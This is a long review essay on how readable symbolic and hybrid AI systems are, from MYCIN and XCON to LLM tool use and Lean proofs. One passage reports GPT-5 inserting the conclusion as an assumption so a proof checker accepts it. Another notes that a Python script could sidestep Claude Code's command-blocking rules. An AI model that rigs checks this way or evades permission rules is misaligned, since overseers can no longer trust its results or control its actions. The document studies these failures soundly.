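The computer scientist William Clancey built a tutoring program, GUIDON, to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. He assumed that rules taken from experts would make sense to students. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of his 1983 article, he reports that GUIDON could show students a rule but could not explain why it was right.

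Clancey's best-known example is the MYCIN rule "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." The drug binds to growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. The rule omits this reason, and MYCIN could choose a drug without it. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey recalls puzzling over the rule soon after joining the project in 1975. He knew what every word meant but could not see why the rule was correct.

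A rule about steroids has the same gap. Under this rule, if a patient with bacterial meningitis is taking steroids and the doctor has only circumstantial evidence of the cause, *E. coli* and two other bacteria become more likely. A doctor can make sense of this by knowing that steroids weaken the immune system, which lets bacteria that normally live in the body cause an infection. MYCIN had no record of that connection, and its rules did not even state that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

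Some conditions in the rules were also misleading. One rule applied only if the patient was over 17 and an alcoholic. The rule's author had included the age to stop MYCIN from asking whether a small child was an alcoholic. Clancey calls this a screening clause. Because it looks exactly like a condition that counts as medical evidence, a student might conclude that alcoholism raises the risk of certain infections only in adults.

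The order of MYCIN's questions raised another problem. An experienced doctor often has a reason for considering one disease before another, and students need to learn that reason. MYCIN tried the rules about a goal in numerical order, which was the order people had entered them. So if a student asked why it had considered alcoholism before steroids, the true answer might have been that the alcoholism rule had a lower number.

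Adding the missing reasons was hard because every reason can have a further reason behind it. Explaining the tetracycline rule soon leads to how molecules bond. When Clancey's team asked doctors to justify rules they believed and followed, the doctors often could not, or did so slowly and tentatively. Clancey concluded that a good explanation connects a rule to something the reader already understands. Most people are satisfied to hear that tetracycline discolours children's teeth and do not ask why that is bad.

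He wrote a program that did this for MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules on bacterial meningitis. It related each rule to the general course of an infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and causes symptoms. For the rule linking alcoholism to one kind of meningitis, the explanation was that alcoholics can inhale organisms from the mouth and throat into their lungs, and that their weakened defences make infection more likely.

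Clancey considered rewriting the rules themselves in these terms but thought a program that reasoned through every step in an infection would diagnose less efficiently, because doctors cannot observe many of the steps and usually infer them after making the diagnosis. The reasons therefore stayed outside MYCIN's rules. They helped a reader judge whether a rule was sound, but MYCIN did not use them to reach its answer.

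The value of a trace therefore depends on who reads it. A passenger who learns that the car stopped for a red light already knows why cars do that. A patient who learns that a rule classified her as high-risk because her white blood cell count was below 2.5 may understand the statement but not know whether to object. By 1993 Clancey had come to think that a program is never a "glass box" in itself, because whether people can see into it depends on how its design fits its users' practices.

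### What happened when XCON grew

MYCIN's readers struggled with individual rules, but the engineers who maintained XCON had to understand how thousands of rules worked together. The computer manufacturer DEC used XCON to check customers' orders and work out how the components should fit together. XCON started in 1980 with about 750 rules.

Seven years later XCON had 6,200 rules, and about half of them changed every year, according to *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987). That is eight or nine changes a day. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but its maintainers found it increasingly hard to change. DEC developed a new rule language, RIME, and began rewriting the whole program in it. Wright (1993) describes the effort of keeping the rules current, consistent and valid as the most serious drawback to emerge after XCON came into use.

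Much of the change was unavoidable because DEC kept introducing new products, which would have required updates to conventional software too. Rules had seemed especially suitable for such updates because a programmer could add one without rewriting the others. *A trade-off between domain knowledge and problem-solving method* explains why this advantage was smaller than it seemed. Adding a rule was easy, but new rules invariably affected how the system already performed.

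For example, suppose an engineer gives the car that must stop at red lights another sensible rule, "if an ambulance is behind, then move forward". On its own, this rule is as clear as the one about red lights. But if an ambulance comes up behind the car at a red light, one rule requires the car to go and the other requires it to stop, so the result depends on which has priority. An engineer can foresee this conflict when there are only two rules, but 6,200 rules form more than 19 million pairs, and some conflicts involve three or more rules.

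The experience of XCON's maintainers shows that skilled engineers can lose track of a program even when they can read every line. But they had to predict how a change would affect every future order, which is harder than inspecting one decision, so their experience does not show that a customer would have struggled to follow the trace for a single order.

### Which rules slow readers down

Experiments can separate the effects of a model's format from those of its size. In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Comprehensibility of Decision Table, Tree and Rule...* (2011), Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues gave 51 business students the same kinds of problems to solve with models in four formats: decision tables, which set out combinations of conditions in a grid; decision trees; ordinary if-then rules; and "oblique" rules, whose conditions are weighted sums of several inputs. The students answered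 most accurately, quickly and confidently with the tables, and most of them preferred tables. Larger models made their answers slower and less accurate.

The students did better or worse with the same logic depending on how the researchers laid it out. A table makes a question about one case easier to answer, because the reader only has to find the right row or column. It also shows whether any combination is missing. But each added yes-or-no condition doubles the size of a full table, so this advantage may not last beyond small models.

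Lage, Chen and colleagues looked more closely at size in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (2019). They recruited 900 people online for six experiments about imaginary aliens, so nobody could answer from general knowledge. Participants read a set of rules that recommended meals in half of the experiments and medical treatments in the other half. Their three tasks were to work out what the rules recommended, check whether a given recommendation was right, and decide whether a change in the alien's condition would alter it.

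The researchers varied three kinds of complexity. They made the rules longer, repeated the same conditions in several rules, and introduced new concepts that stood for combinations of conditions. New concepts slowed people down the most, while repeated conditions had little effect. These patterns were similar across the tasks and in both settings. Complexity affected people's speed much more clearly than their accuracy, so most could still work through the harder rules if they took longer.

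The finding about new concepts seems to conflict with Clancey's advice to explain rules through intermediate concepts such as "compromised host" (a patient with weakened defences). But doctors already know that concept, so it summarizes several facts for them at once, whereas Lage and colleagues' participants had to learn each new concept from its definition and keep it in mind. This suggests building hybrids with intermediate symbols that their readers already know, and avoiding ones that only make the rules shorter.

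Rules also seem harder to follow when a system learns its own intermediate concepts, as Bizzaro and Daniele's did for noughts and crosses, because a reader has to work out what each concept means before using it.

### Rules that teach and rules that get in the way

A stronger test of understanding is whether a rule lets people do something they could not do before. The computer scientist Donald Michie proposed this standard in the 1980s, when he called a learning program "ultra-strong" if people performed a task better after studying what the program had learned.

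Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues tested this in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018), using inductive logic programming, a method that learns logical rules from examples. In one experiment, participants read short programs that defined relationships between people, such as "grandparent". They had more trouble when a program was complex or contained an intermediate relation with a meaningless name. The finding about names supports Wentworth's claim that a model's readability depends largely on its labels.

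In the second experiment, participants failed to learn a relation from examples alone, but they could apply it correctly after seeing the definition that a learning program called Metagol had produced from examples. Some relations are therefore hard for people to discover but easy to use once stated. This is the best experimental evidence that learned rules are readable. However, the definitions were short and used exact logic, and participants had to apply a rule rather than judge whether it was right.

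*Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2021), by Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, showed that rules learned by a program can also make people worse at a task. Participants learned a simple two-player game, some with the help of such rules and others by practising on their own. Some rules helped, but others left participants playing significantly worse than those who had practised alone.

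The researchers explained the difference with what they called a cognitive window. A rule must be simple enough for a person to learn, and applying it must take less mental effort than solving the problem without it. In noughts and crosses, "Complete a line of three if you can" saves a player effort. A rule that requires her to imagine every reply to every move, and then every answer to each reply, is correct and may be short, but it saves her no effort over working out the move herself. A short rule can therefore be hard to use if following it takes many steps, so the number of conditions in a rule is a poor measure of how readable it is.

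### Clear models and missed mistakes

People who want to catch a system's mistakes need a trace most. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), by Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, found that seeing how a model works can make people worse at catching its mistakes. Across its experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model.

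The model was a weighted sum of features such as floor area and the number of bathrooms. Some participants saw a model with two features and others saw one with eight. Some saw the weights, and others saw only the inputs and the predicted price. Every version made the same predictions, so any difference in people's answers came from how much they had seen.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at predicting the price it would give. In this sense they understood it, and this supports the idea that small, open models are easier to simulate. But they did not follow the model's advice more closely than other participants did, even when doing so would have helped them.

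Some apartments were unusual, such as a small one with one bedroom and three bathrooms. A model that adds a fixed amount for every bathroom will price it far too high. Participants who saw the weights could work this out more easily, yet they corrected the mistake less than those who could not see them. Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, in *Symbols and Neurons*, a 2026 review of symbolic methods for explaining neural networks, attribute this to information overload and to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure one sees. They recommend messages that draw attention to unusual inputs.

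The apartment model used a weighted sum rather than a set of rules, and a trace of rules might make some mistakes easier to see, such as a red light reported where there is no traffic signal. The apartment model's inputs were correct, and the fault was in how it combined them. A hybrid can report a false fact or combine true ones badly, and these experiments suggest that its readers may miss the second kind of mistake even when they can see the rule.

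They also show why a test of understanding has to match the purpose of the explanation. A researcher who had only asked people to predict the model's output would have judged the clear, two-feature model a success. Asking people how well they understood the model might have been even more misleading. Stan and colleagues cite a review that identified twenty cognitive biases affecting how people interpret rules. One is confirmation bias, which leads people to favour rules that agree with what they already think.

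### How often researchers ask people

Few papers on explainable AI test their explanations on people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on the subject. Only 253 mentioned something like a user test or interview in their titles or abstracts. The researchers read those 253 and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, had tested an explanation on people.

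The true share is higher, since a paper can report a user study without mentioning it in the abstract. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, analysed 607 explainable AI papers with user studies, nearly five times as many as Suh and colleagues had found. An earlier review, which Suh and colleagues cite, examined 300 papers from leading conferences and found that only one in five had evaluated a method with users, which is probably a better estimate for prominent work.

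Some researchers skipped the test because, they said, their method was explainable by design and needed no experiment. This argument is especially relevant to hybrids. MYCIN is a good counterexample because its designers could read every rule and still did not foresee what students would find missing.

Many of the studies are also weak. Of the 128 that Suh and colleagues counted, 13 did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Several asked participants little more than whether they found the output explainable. Others compared the new explanation with one that contained obvious errors. Pičulin and colleagues found that most studies had no proper comparison, such as a placebo explanation that looks informative but is unrelated to the model's decision. Without such a comparison, researchers cannot tell whether the content of an explanation helped people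 or whether they were merely reassured by having an explanation.

There is little evidence on hybrids in particular. Stan and colleagues reviewed 273 studies that used symbols to explain or constrain neural networks, 45% of them on hybrid designs, and report that studies with human participants are scarce. Delvecchio and colleagues write that researchers often test new hybrids on artificial tasks tailored to the method's strengths. Even a careful user study on such a task would show little about how people cope with a hybrid at work.

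In *NEURON*, Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026) make a claim about human understanding without any evidence from people. They describe a system that predicts whether patients with acute heart failure will die in hospital. They call it neuro-symbolic because it adds information from SNOMED CT, a standard hierarchy of medical terms, to ordinary prediction models. This made the predictions slightly more accurate.

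To explain a prediction, NEURON first uses SHAP, a post-hoc method, to estimate how much each input contributed. A language model then combines these estimates with the patient's notes and general medical knowledge to write a short account. One such account attributes a patient's higher risk to the combination of poor kidney function, low urine output and low blood oxygen. This is far easier to read than a list of numbers, but it does not trace how the predictive model reached its result, because that model did not reason from those statements. Much of the information from SNOMED CT also reaches the predictive model as 32 numbers with no individual meanings, which the explanation treats as a single factor.

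Chandrasekaran and colleagues report that these accounts scored 0.81 on "human-aligned" measures, compared with 0.56 for the SHAP results written out as text. A second language model gave the scores, and no clinician took part. The separate scores are more informative than the average:

| Measure, scored by a language model from 0 to 1 | SHAP as text | NEURON's account |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.75 | 0.76 |
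| Plausibility | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Usefulness | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Sensemaking | 0.27 | 0.79 |

Nearly all of the improvement was in how convincing and helpful the judge found the text, and faithfulness hardly changed. When the researchers used a smaller language model to write the accounts, some wrongly stated that a patient was receiving two heart drugs. The scores show only how one language model rated the text. Chandrasekaran and colleagues acknowledge that a language model may be a biased judge, and they plan to survey clinicians next.

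### From small rules to working systems

The experiments indicate that people can use a handful of short rules with familiar terms to work out what a system will do in a given case, and can sometimes learn a skill from such rules. Longer rules and new concepts slow them down, and rules that take many steps to apply can leave them worse off than having no rules. There is much weaker evidence that readable models help people catch mistakes, and the largest set of experiments suggests they make mistakes harder to catch.

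How far this carries over to larger systems depends partly on how much a person has to read. The trace of one decision may be short even in a hybrid with thousands of rules. But Cyc's arguments often run to a hundred steps, and no experiment described here used anything that long. If a reader judges each step correctly 99% of the time, and her mistakes are independent, she has a 37% chance of judging all hundred correctly.

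Unlike many real users, the participants also had little at stake and knew nothing about the subject, the diets of aliens. They were students and people recruited online. A radiologist reading a trace about a knee might do much better because she knows the terms and can compare the symbols with the x-ray. But she is also busy and may stop checking a system that is usually right. The laboratory results do not show which effect is stronger.

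To settle the matter, a study could give professionals a working hybrid whose rules are readable and whose symbols have passed tests against people's labels. Radiologists who grade arthritis would be suitable participants, since Koh and colleagues only simulated radiologists' corrections. The researchers would randomly assign each radiologist to see the system's grade alone, with its real trace, with a heat map, or with a placebo, which could be a trace from another patient with the same grade.

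Some cases would contain planted mistakes, half in a symbol and half in a rule, and the traces would vary from three steps to thirty. The main result would be how many of these mistakes the radiologists caught, along with how many correct grades they rejected and how long they took. If each person judged a single faulty case, the researchers would need about 170 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 50% to 65%. They would need considerably fewer if each radiologist judged many cases.

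If radiologists with the real trace caught more mistakes than those with the placebo, that would be the evidence now missing that a hybrid's trace helps people catch errors, at least for that task and for traces of that length. If they did no better, a readable trace would still be useful to engineers and auditors with time to study it, but a hospital would have little reason to rely on it as a safeguard when radiologists are making decisions.

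## Language models with symbolic tools: what a checked answer explains

Most people who use a hybrid system today use a language model with tools. The model can run code, pass a problem to a logic solver, or submit a proof to a program that checks it. Marcus thinks these systems vindicate his views. What the tool computes and what the model determined before the tool ran matter more to an inspector than whether the system is called a hybrid.

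### Marcus's claim of vindication

In 2025 Marcus argued, in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, that AI companies had unintentionally proved him right. OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 were language models that could write and run Python code while working on a problem. Python follows exact rules, so in Marcus's view a model that relies on it is a hybrid. Belle and Marcus add that people often credit the language model alone with reasoning that depends on symbolic tools.

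Marcus went further in April 2026, after a packaging mistake exposed the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. According to Fortune (2026), the leak contained around 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, his description of Claude Code, Marcus wrote that the leak proved the program was not pure deep learning. As evidence he cited print.ts, which he described as a 3,167-line "kernel" at the program's centre, largely one big if-then conditional with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting. He thought that John McCarthy and other founders of symbolic AI would have recognized it at once. He concluded that Claude Code is better "because it is neurosymbolic", not because of scaling.

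In a footnote, Marcus wrote that the symbolic part of Claude Code "is a mess" and that AI also needs major advances in software engineering. He considered Claude Code only the first of the four steps he had proposed in 2020.

### What the file does

The file, print.ts, has a narrower job than Marcus's description suggests. Claude Code normally runs as a conversation in a terminal window, but a programmer can also start it with the option "-p" or "--print", which runs it non-interactively, according to Anthropic's documentation. *Inside Claude Code*, a programmer's map of the source, shows that print.ts runs this second mode. It sorts incoming messages by type, such as a request to interrupt the current turn, switch to another model or end the session. The file has about 4,400 lines. *The 3,167-Line Function* (2026), an AI-generated summary from gentic.news, attributes the 3,167 lines to one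 function that also handles logins, rate limits and plug-ins.

The central loop is in a different file, query.ts, as 0xlumos also found in *Inside Claude Code's Source Code*. It sends the conversation to the model, carries out the tool calls the model requests, adds the results to the conversation, and repeats until the model requests no more tools or reaches a limit. Marcus could have based his argument on this file, which is also exact, rule-following code around a neural network. But the loop leaves the important choices to the model, including which file to open, what to change in it, and when the work is finished.

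The leak made public half a million lines of the code surrounding the model, but not the model's weights. Anyone with a copy can find out when Claude Code retries a failed request, but not why the model rewrote one function and left another alone.

A session record is more useful to an inspector because it lists the files the model read, the commands it ran and their results. If a program breaks after an edit, the record can show that the model never ran the tests. The record logs what the model did, but any reasons in it are the model's own account.

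It is also doubtful that the branching code explains Claude Code's success. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven coding agents. It uses "harness" for everything around the model, including the loop, tools, memory and safety checks. The smallest harness, Mini-SWE-Agent, has about 100 lines and gives the model a single tool, a command line. Its reported score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, was at least 74%, compared with 72.7% for Claude Code. These scores show that a model can repair software about as well with very little code around it, though they don't rank the two programs because they come from different models and dates.

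A weaker version of Marcus's claim still holds in this comparison, because even the smallest agent needs a command line that executes programs exactly. Barbaste and colleagues also cite an experiment in which improving an agent's tools and memory raised its score, while changing only its standing instructions did not.

### Whether ordinary code counts

If running Python makes a model neuro-symbolic, the term excludes very little. In a Hacker News discussion of Marcus's 2025 essay, *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI*, one commenter pointed out that by this standard the major AI companies had been "winning" since 2022. Another replied that Marcus's whole point was that leaders of the field had dismissed the need for such tools. That is a fair defence of Marcus's role in the debate, but it doesn't make the broad definition more informative.

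In a footnote, Belle and Marcus call it "a nuanced point of debate" whether adding a Python interpreter counts as neuro-symbolic in the same way as adding a SAT solver, and they leave the question open. A SAT solver is a program that works out whether some combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true.

Suppose a customer asks a model how much of a purchase a shop will refund. If the model writes a program that multiplies the price by 0.8, the customer can see the 20% deduction and dispute it. But the model could also write a program that just prints "40". Python would execute either program exactly, but the second wouldn't show the customer how the model arrived at the amount. A solver's input, by contrast, normally has to state the conditions of the problem, which gives a reader more to check.

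### When the model writes the logic

Belle and Marcus describe a simple way to hand part of a question to a symbolic program. ChatGPT might give the wrong distance between Chicago and Tokyo, but an extension can turn the question into a lookup in Wolfram Alpha, a system that answers factual and mathematical queries. Logic-LM, which Pan and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies the same idea to reasoning:

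1. A language model reads a problem in English and writes its facts, rules and question as logical formulas.
2. A solver works out what follows from the formulas.
3. The system turns the solver's result into an answer in words.

The solver computes the answer, so its derivation faithfully explains the second step. This makes Logic-LM easier to inspect than a system in which a language model answers first and Cyc then searches for a justification. But the solver has no access to the English text and solves whatever formulas it receives.

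Suppose a text states that a car may go only if the light is green, and that the light is green. A language model asked whether the car may go could easily reverse the first statement, taking it to mean that the car may go if the light is green.

| | Correct translation | Wrong translation |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | If the car may go, the light is green | If the light is green, the car may go |
| Fact | The light is green | The light is green |
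| Solver's result | The question remains open | The car may go |

The solver reasons correctly in both cases. Under the original rule, a green light is necessary but might not be enough, because there could be a child on the crossing, whereas the wrong translation makes it enough.

Suppose the text adds that the car may not go while a pedestrian is on the crossing, and that a child is there now. The correct translation then implies "the car may not go", while the wrong one implies both "the car may go" and "the car may not go". In classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, so a solver that only tries to prove "the car may go" will succeed. A careful system has to check the formulas for contradictions first.

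A reader who compares the formula with the sentence can see that the formula reverses the rule. If a language model had only answered "yes", she would have had nothing to compare. But she has to be able to read logic, and a contract or a medical guideline may need hundreds of formulas.

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) proposes an automatic check. A model translates a sentence into logic, translates the formula back into English, and then translates that English into logic again. A solver tests whether the two formulas are equivalent. This catches translations that change along the way, but it can miss an error that appears in both formulas. The reversed rule about the light would come back as "if the light is green, the car may go", which leads to the same wrong formula again. Finding this error requires comparing the original sentence with the English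 translation of the formula. The method includes a separate check that does this, but it also relies on a judgement about meaning.

### How often the translation is wrong

Several experiments in 2026 measured the gap between formulas that a computer accepts and formulas that mean the right thing. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) gave 303 reasoning problems in English to two language models from 2025, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. The models had to translate each problem into Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, and then prove the conclusion true, prove it false, or report that the premises did not settle it.

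When the models could translate and prove in one pass and choose their own answer, 94% to 98% of the answers they gave as definitely true or false were right. Kim and colleagues found no evidence that the models systematically distorted their translations to get a proof accepted, though they warn that their tests could have missed some cases.

More problems appeared when the researchers made the models settle the translation before writing the proof. In 107 of 909 attempts, GPT-5 added an assumption to a translation that it was supposed to leave unchanged. Another language model classified 105 of these additions, and in 59 of them the new assumption was the conclusion itself. Lean accepts such a proof because any statement follows from itself. Comparing the two versions of the translation immediately reveals the addition.

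DeepSeek-R1 rarely changed a finished translation, but it made mistakes while translating, and this comparison can't detect those mistakes. In one problem, a premise was about winning at a place and the conclusion was about winning at an event held there. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it were about the event, so there was nothing left to prove. In another, it translated a design "by Max" as a design that Max adores, and the model checking for errors did not detect the mistake.

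Models have also mistranslated many mathematical statements, even though these are more precise than everyday English. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues tested translations of 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. An agent based on GPT-5.2 could search for definitions and use Lean's error messages to repair its work. Lean accepted 87.2% of its translations as well formed, but only 57.7% also passed a check by two language models that compared their meaning with the original. Human reviewers examined the 67 translations that passed the first test but failed the second, confirming 54 as real errors and judging the other 13 faithful.

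Error messages from Lean helped the agent produce many more well-formed statements, but nearly half of the additional ones failed the test of whether they kept the intended meaning. An agent that keeps revising a statement until Lean accepts it can end up with a different theorem from the one intended.

Newer models make far fewer such mistakes. GPT-5.2 accepted 83% of the statements that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each translated in a single attempt, compared with 21% of its own under the same conditions. A review of the 54 well-formed translations that it rejected found real errors in only four. Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the two models reviewing them, so it was judging some of its own work, although Zhang and colleagues had checked the method against human judgements. Mistranslation is therefore becoming a small problem for textbook mathematics. Even there, people sometimes disagree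 about what counts as a faithful translation, and pairs of human reviewers agreed on 76% to 91% of cases.

Legal language is harder because much of its meaning goes unstated. *Know Your Limits* (2026) identifies translation as the "primary bottleneck" for hybrids that reason about contracts. Language models often found that a contract supported a conclusion when the solver found that it did not, because the formulas lacked a necessary assumption. For example, a duty to return all "materials" covers photocopies only if photocopies count as materials. The language models were more accurate overall because they filled such gaps, but they relied on assumptions the contract did not contain. A solver's failure to reach the conclusion can be useful to a lawyer, because it shows that somebody still has to decide what "materials" means.

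### What a proof checked in Lean establishes

Formal verification means checking by computer that a proof or program meets a precisely written specification. In Lean, the specification is the theorem. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. Mathematicians have to trust the kernel, but not whoever or whatever wrote the proof.

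AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, takes advantage of this. Marcus counted it as neuro-symbolic in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* (2024). Belle and Marcus describe it as a language model that feeds a search through proofs in Lean. In this kind of search, the model suggests a next step, and Lean either rejects it or works out what remains to be proved. This repeats until nothing is left to prove. Because Lean checks each step, a bad suggestion wastes time but can't get into the finished proof.

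The car in the running example has no such protection, because a correct rule applied to a false "pedestrian" symbol produces a wrong action. A checked proof is more like Fok and Weld's maze, where a person can confirm the path without knowing how the program found it.

Such a check can confirm an answer without showing how it was found. For example, anyone can confirm that 8,051 is 83 × 97 by multiplying the two numbers. The person who found these factors may have tried every prime number in turn, or may have noticed that 8,051 is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). The check is equally conclusive in both cases, but the second method also makes the result easier to understand and suggests how to factor other numbers.

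AI-written mathematics made this difference important in the autumn of 2026. On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. About 45% of them came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error. Lean would reject a proof in which a sign error broke a step, but it would accept a valid proof of a theorem stated with the wrong sign.

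In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which settle a question about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson noted in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that both came with versions for Lean, a proof checker. The theorem is that no method can compute the permanent, a quantity calculated from a grid of numbers, with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially with the size of the grid. Other researchers can build on this result without following the proof, but to learn why the permanent is so hard to compute, they have to study the argument. A formal proof may be harder to read than an ordinary one because it includes every small step.

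A Lean proof does help answer some questions about the argument. A mathematician can have Lean list the axioms the proof depends on. She can also delete one of the theorem's conditions and run the check again. If Lean still accepts the proof, the condition was unnecessary. Otherwise, this proof used the condition, though another might not need it.

The finished proof does not record how the model arrived at it. A full log of the search would include the failed attempts but not the reason the network ranked one step above another, just as AlphaGo's search does not explain its network's scores. This may matter little to a mathematician who only needs the theorem, but it matters more to a safety researcher who wants to know what the model was doing while it worked, because an acceptable proof is no evidence about the rest of the model's behaviour.

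Most decisions that people want to inspect cannot be proved correct the way a theorem can. Lean could check that a bank applied its lending formula correctly, but not that the applicant will repay the loan or that the formula is fair.

### Layers that block forbidden actions

A decision layer checks a model's proposed actions against written rules before the system carries them out. Marra and colleagues discuss a version called a shield, which can also block dangerous actions while an agent is still learning by trial and error. This is useful for a self-driving car, which could otherwise hit pedestrians while learning to avoid them.

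Claude Code contains a decision layer too. In the version that leaked in March 2026, 0xlumos found a six-step check that every tool call has to pass. A user can, for example, forbid commands that begin with "rm -rf", which deletes whole folders without asking for confirmation. The program splits each command line into parts and tests each one, so a forbidden deletion can't get through inside a longer command. When the layer blocks a command, a person can find the rule responsible. The layer is a much better example of readable symbolic control than print.ts.

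The protection depends on both the rules and the settings. If the user has allowed Claude Code to run Python, a Python script could delete the same folders without using "rm". One mode approves every request automatically, and another lets a classifier approve commands in the user's place, so the reason for an approval may no longer be a rule that anyone can read.

For a physical system, Marra and colleagues point out that a shield's guarantee also depends on assumptions about perception and the environment. Suppose a shield never lets the car drive on when the "pedestrian" symbol is on, and that the brakes always work. The car can then drive at a pedestrian only if the network fails to report her, so

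P(the car drives at a pedestrian) ≤ P(the network misses the pedestrian).

If the network misses one pedestrian in 1,000, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one miss in 1,000 encounters is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, even if the shield applies its rule correctly every time. A reasoning shortcut would weaken the guarantee further, because the network might regularly label pedestrians as something else.

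A shield also has to act early enough. If it forbids a car to continue only once a pedestrian is directly ahead, a fast car may be unable to stop in time. The shield could check the consequences of actions several steps ahead, but the number of possible sequences grows quickly. Three possible actions at each of 20 steps give about 3.5 billion sequences. When a full guarantee would take too much computation, Marra and colleagues suggest calculating a limit on the probability of failure, certifying individual parts, or guaranteeing safety only under stated conditions. Researchers still have to establish when guarantees about separate parts hold for the whole system.

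A decision layer can explain only the decisions it forbids or changes. If it stops the car from turning left into a cyclist, it can identify the rule that the turn would have broken. If it allows the turn, it can show at most that no rule prohibited it, which does not explain why the network chose to turn left.

### Which questions each design answers

These designs help with different questions that an inspector may ask.

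| Design | Why this output? | What would have changed it? | What will it do in new cases? | Is the output correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that runs code | Shows what the code computed, but not why the model wrote it | Exact answer for changes to the code or its inputs | Needs testing | Only if someone checks the code and its inputs |
| Model with a logic solver | Shows how the answer follows from the formulas | Exact answer for changes to the formulas | Needs tests of the translation | Yes, if the translation and the premises are right |
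| Model with a Lean checker | Shows why the theorem holds, but not how the model found the proof | Shows which assumptions the proof uses | Will not pass an invalid proof, but may find none | Yes, for the theorem as written |
| Model with a decision layer | Explains blocked actions only | Exact answer for changes to the rules or reported facts | Will not break the rules, if the reported facts are right | Rules out only the errors that the rules cover |

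A designer can make any of them easier to inspect by giving the model a smaller part of the decision. In Yang's example of an agent that pays refunds, the company could write the refund rule itself and use the model only to extract facts from the customer's message. Suppose the rule allows refunds for 30 days, and a customer who bought a lamp on March 3 asks for a refund on March 28. If the model misreads the purchase date as February 3, the program will count 53 days and refuse. The customer can find the mistake without understanding the model or reading any logic, as long as she can see the date the program used, and she can correct it with her receipt.

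## What readable structure costs

A shop can write down its refund rule in a few minutes and have a program follow it without losing accuracy. For harder decisions, many engineers assume that a readable system will be less accurate than an opaque one. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, disputed this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions...* (2019). She called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict, and argued for simple models wherever a decision could seriously harm someone.

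### Short rules for tables of data

Rudin's evidence is strongest for data that come as a table whose columns already mean something to people, such as age or blood pressure. Her best-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial program with a secret formula. Courts in several US states use it to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and it may draw on more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin and her colleagues wrote a program called CORELS, which searches for the best short list of rules. From records in Broward County, Florida, it produced this complete model:

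- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The list was about as accurate as COMPAS. A defendant can check it against his own record in a minute, whereas a typing error in one of COMPAS's many inputs could raise his score without anyone noticing.

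Rudin explained such results by arguing that many different models usually fit the same records about equally well. If there are enough of them, at least one is probably simple enough to read, so a developer should look for it before settling for an opaque model. She also objected to post-hoc explanations of opaque models, because an explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases misdescribes it in the other 10%. If the explanation always agreed, it could replace the model.

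Predicting arrests is a favourable case for Rudin because no known method does it well, so a short list of rules loses little accuracy. She also accepted that finding a good simple model can take a lot of computation and expert work.

Readable systems lose more performance when the signals are complicated. *Learning Interpretable Rules from Neural Networks* (Seifi, Sukianto and colleagues, 2025) compares three systems that recognize hand gestures by radar. On people the systems had not been tuned to, a set of hand-built rules had an F1 score of 79.7%, a hybrid that learns an ordered list of rules scored about 90%, and a neural network scored 95%.

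After the researchers tuned each system to individual users, the order reversed. The hand-built rules reached 94.9% accuracy, the hybrid 93.1% and the network 90.2%. The network's task was harder because it also had to detect whether anyone was making a gesture. Even so, differences between people seem to explain most of the rules' earlier disadvantage. The hybrid needed only five rules for each user, with about 27 conditions in total.

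### Readable parts for images

An image has no meaningful columns, so Rudin's group tried to make the network itself easier to follow. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a new photograph with parts of its training photographs. Training selects ten of these parts, called prototypes, for each species. The network scores how closely each prototype matches some region of the new image, then adds up the weighted scores. A user can see that the network chose a species because, for example, the bird's wing resembles the wing in a prototype. The readable networks were at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary networks they were built from.

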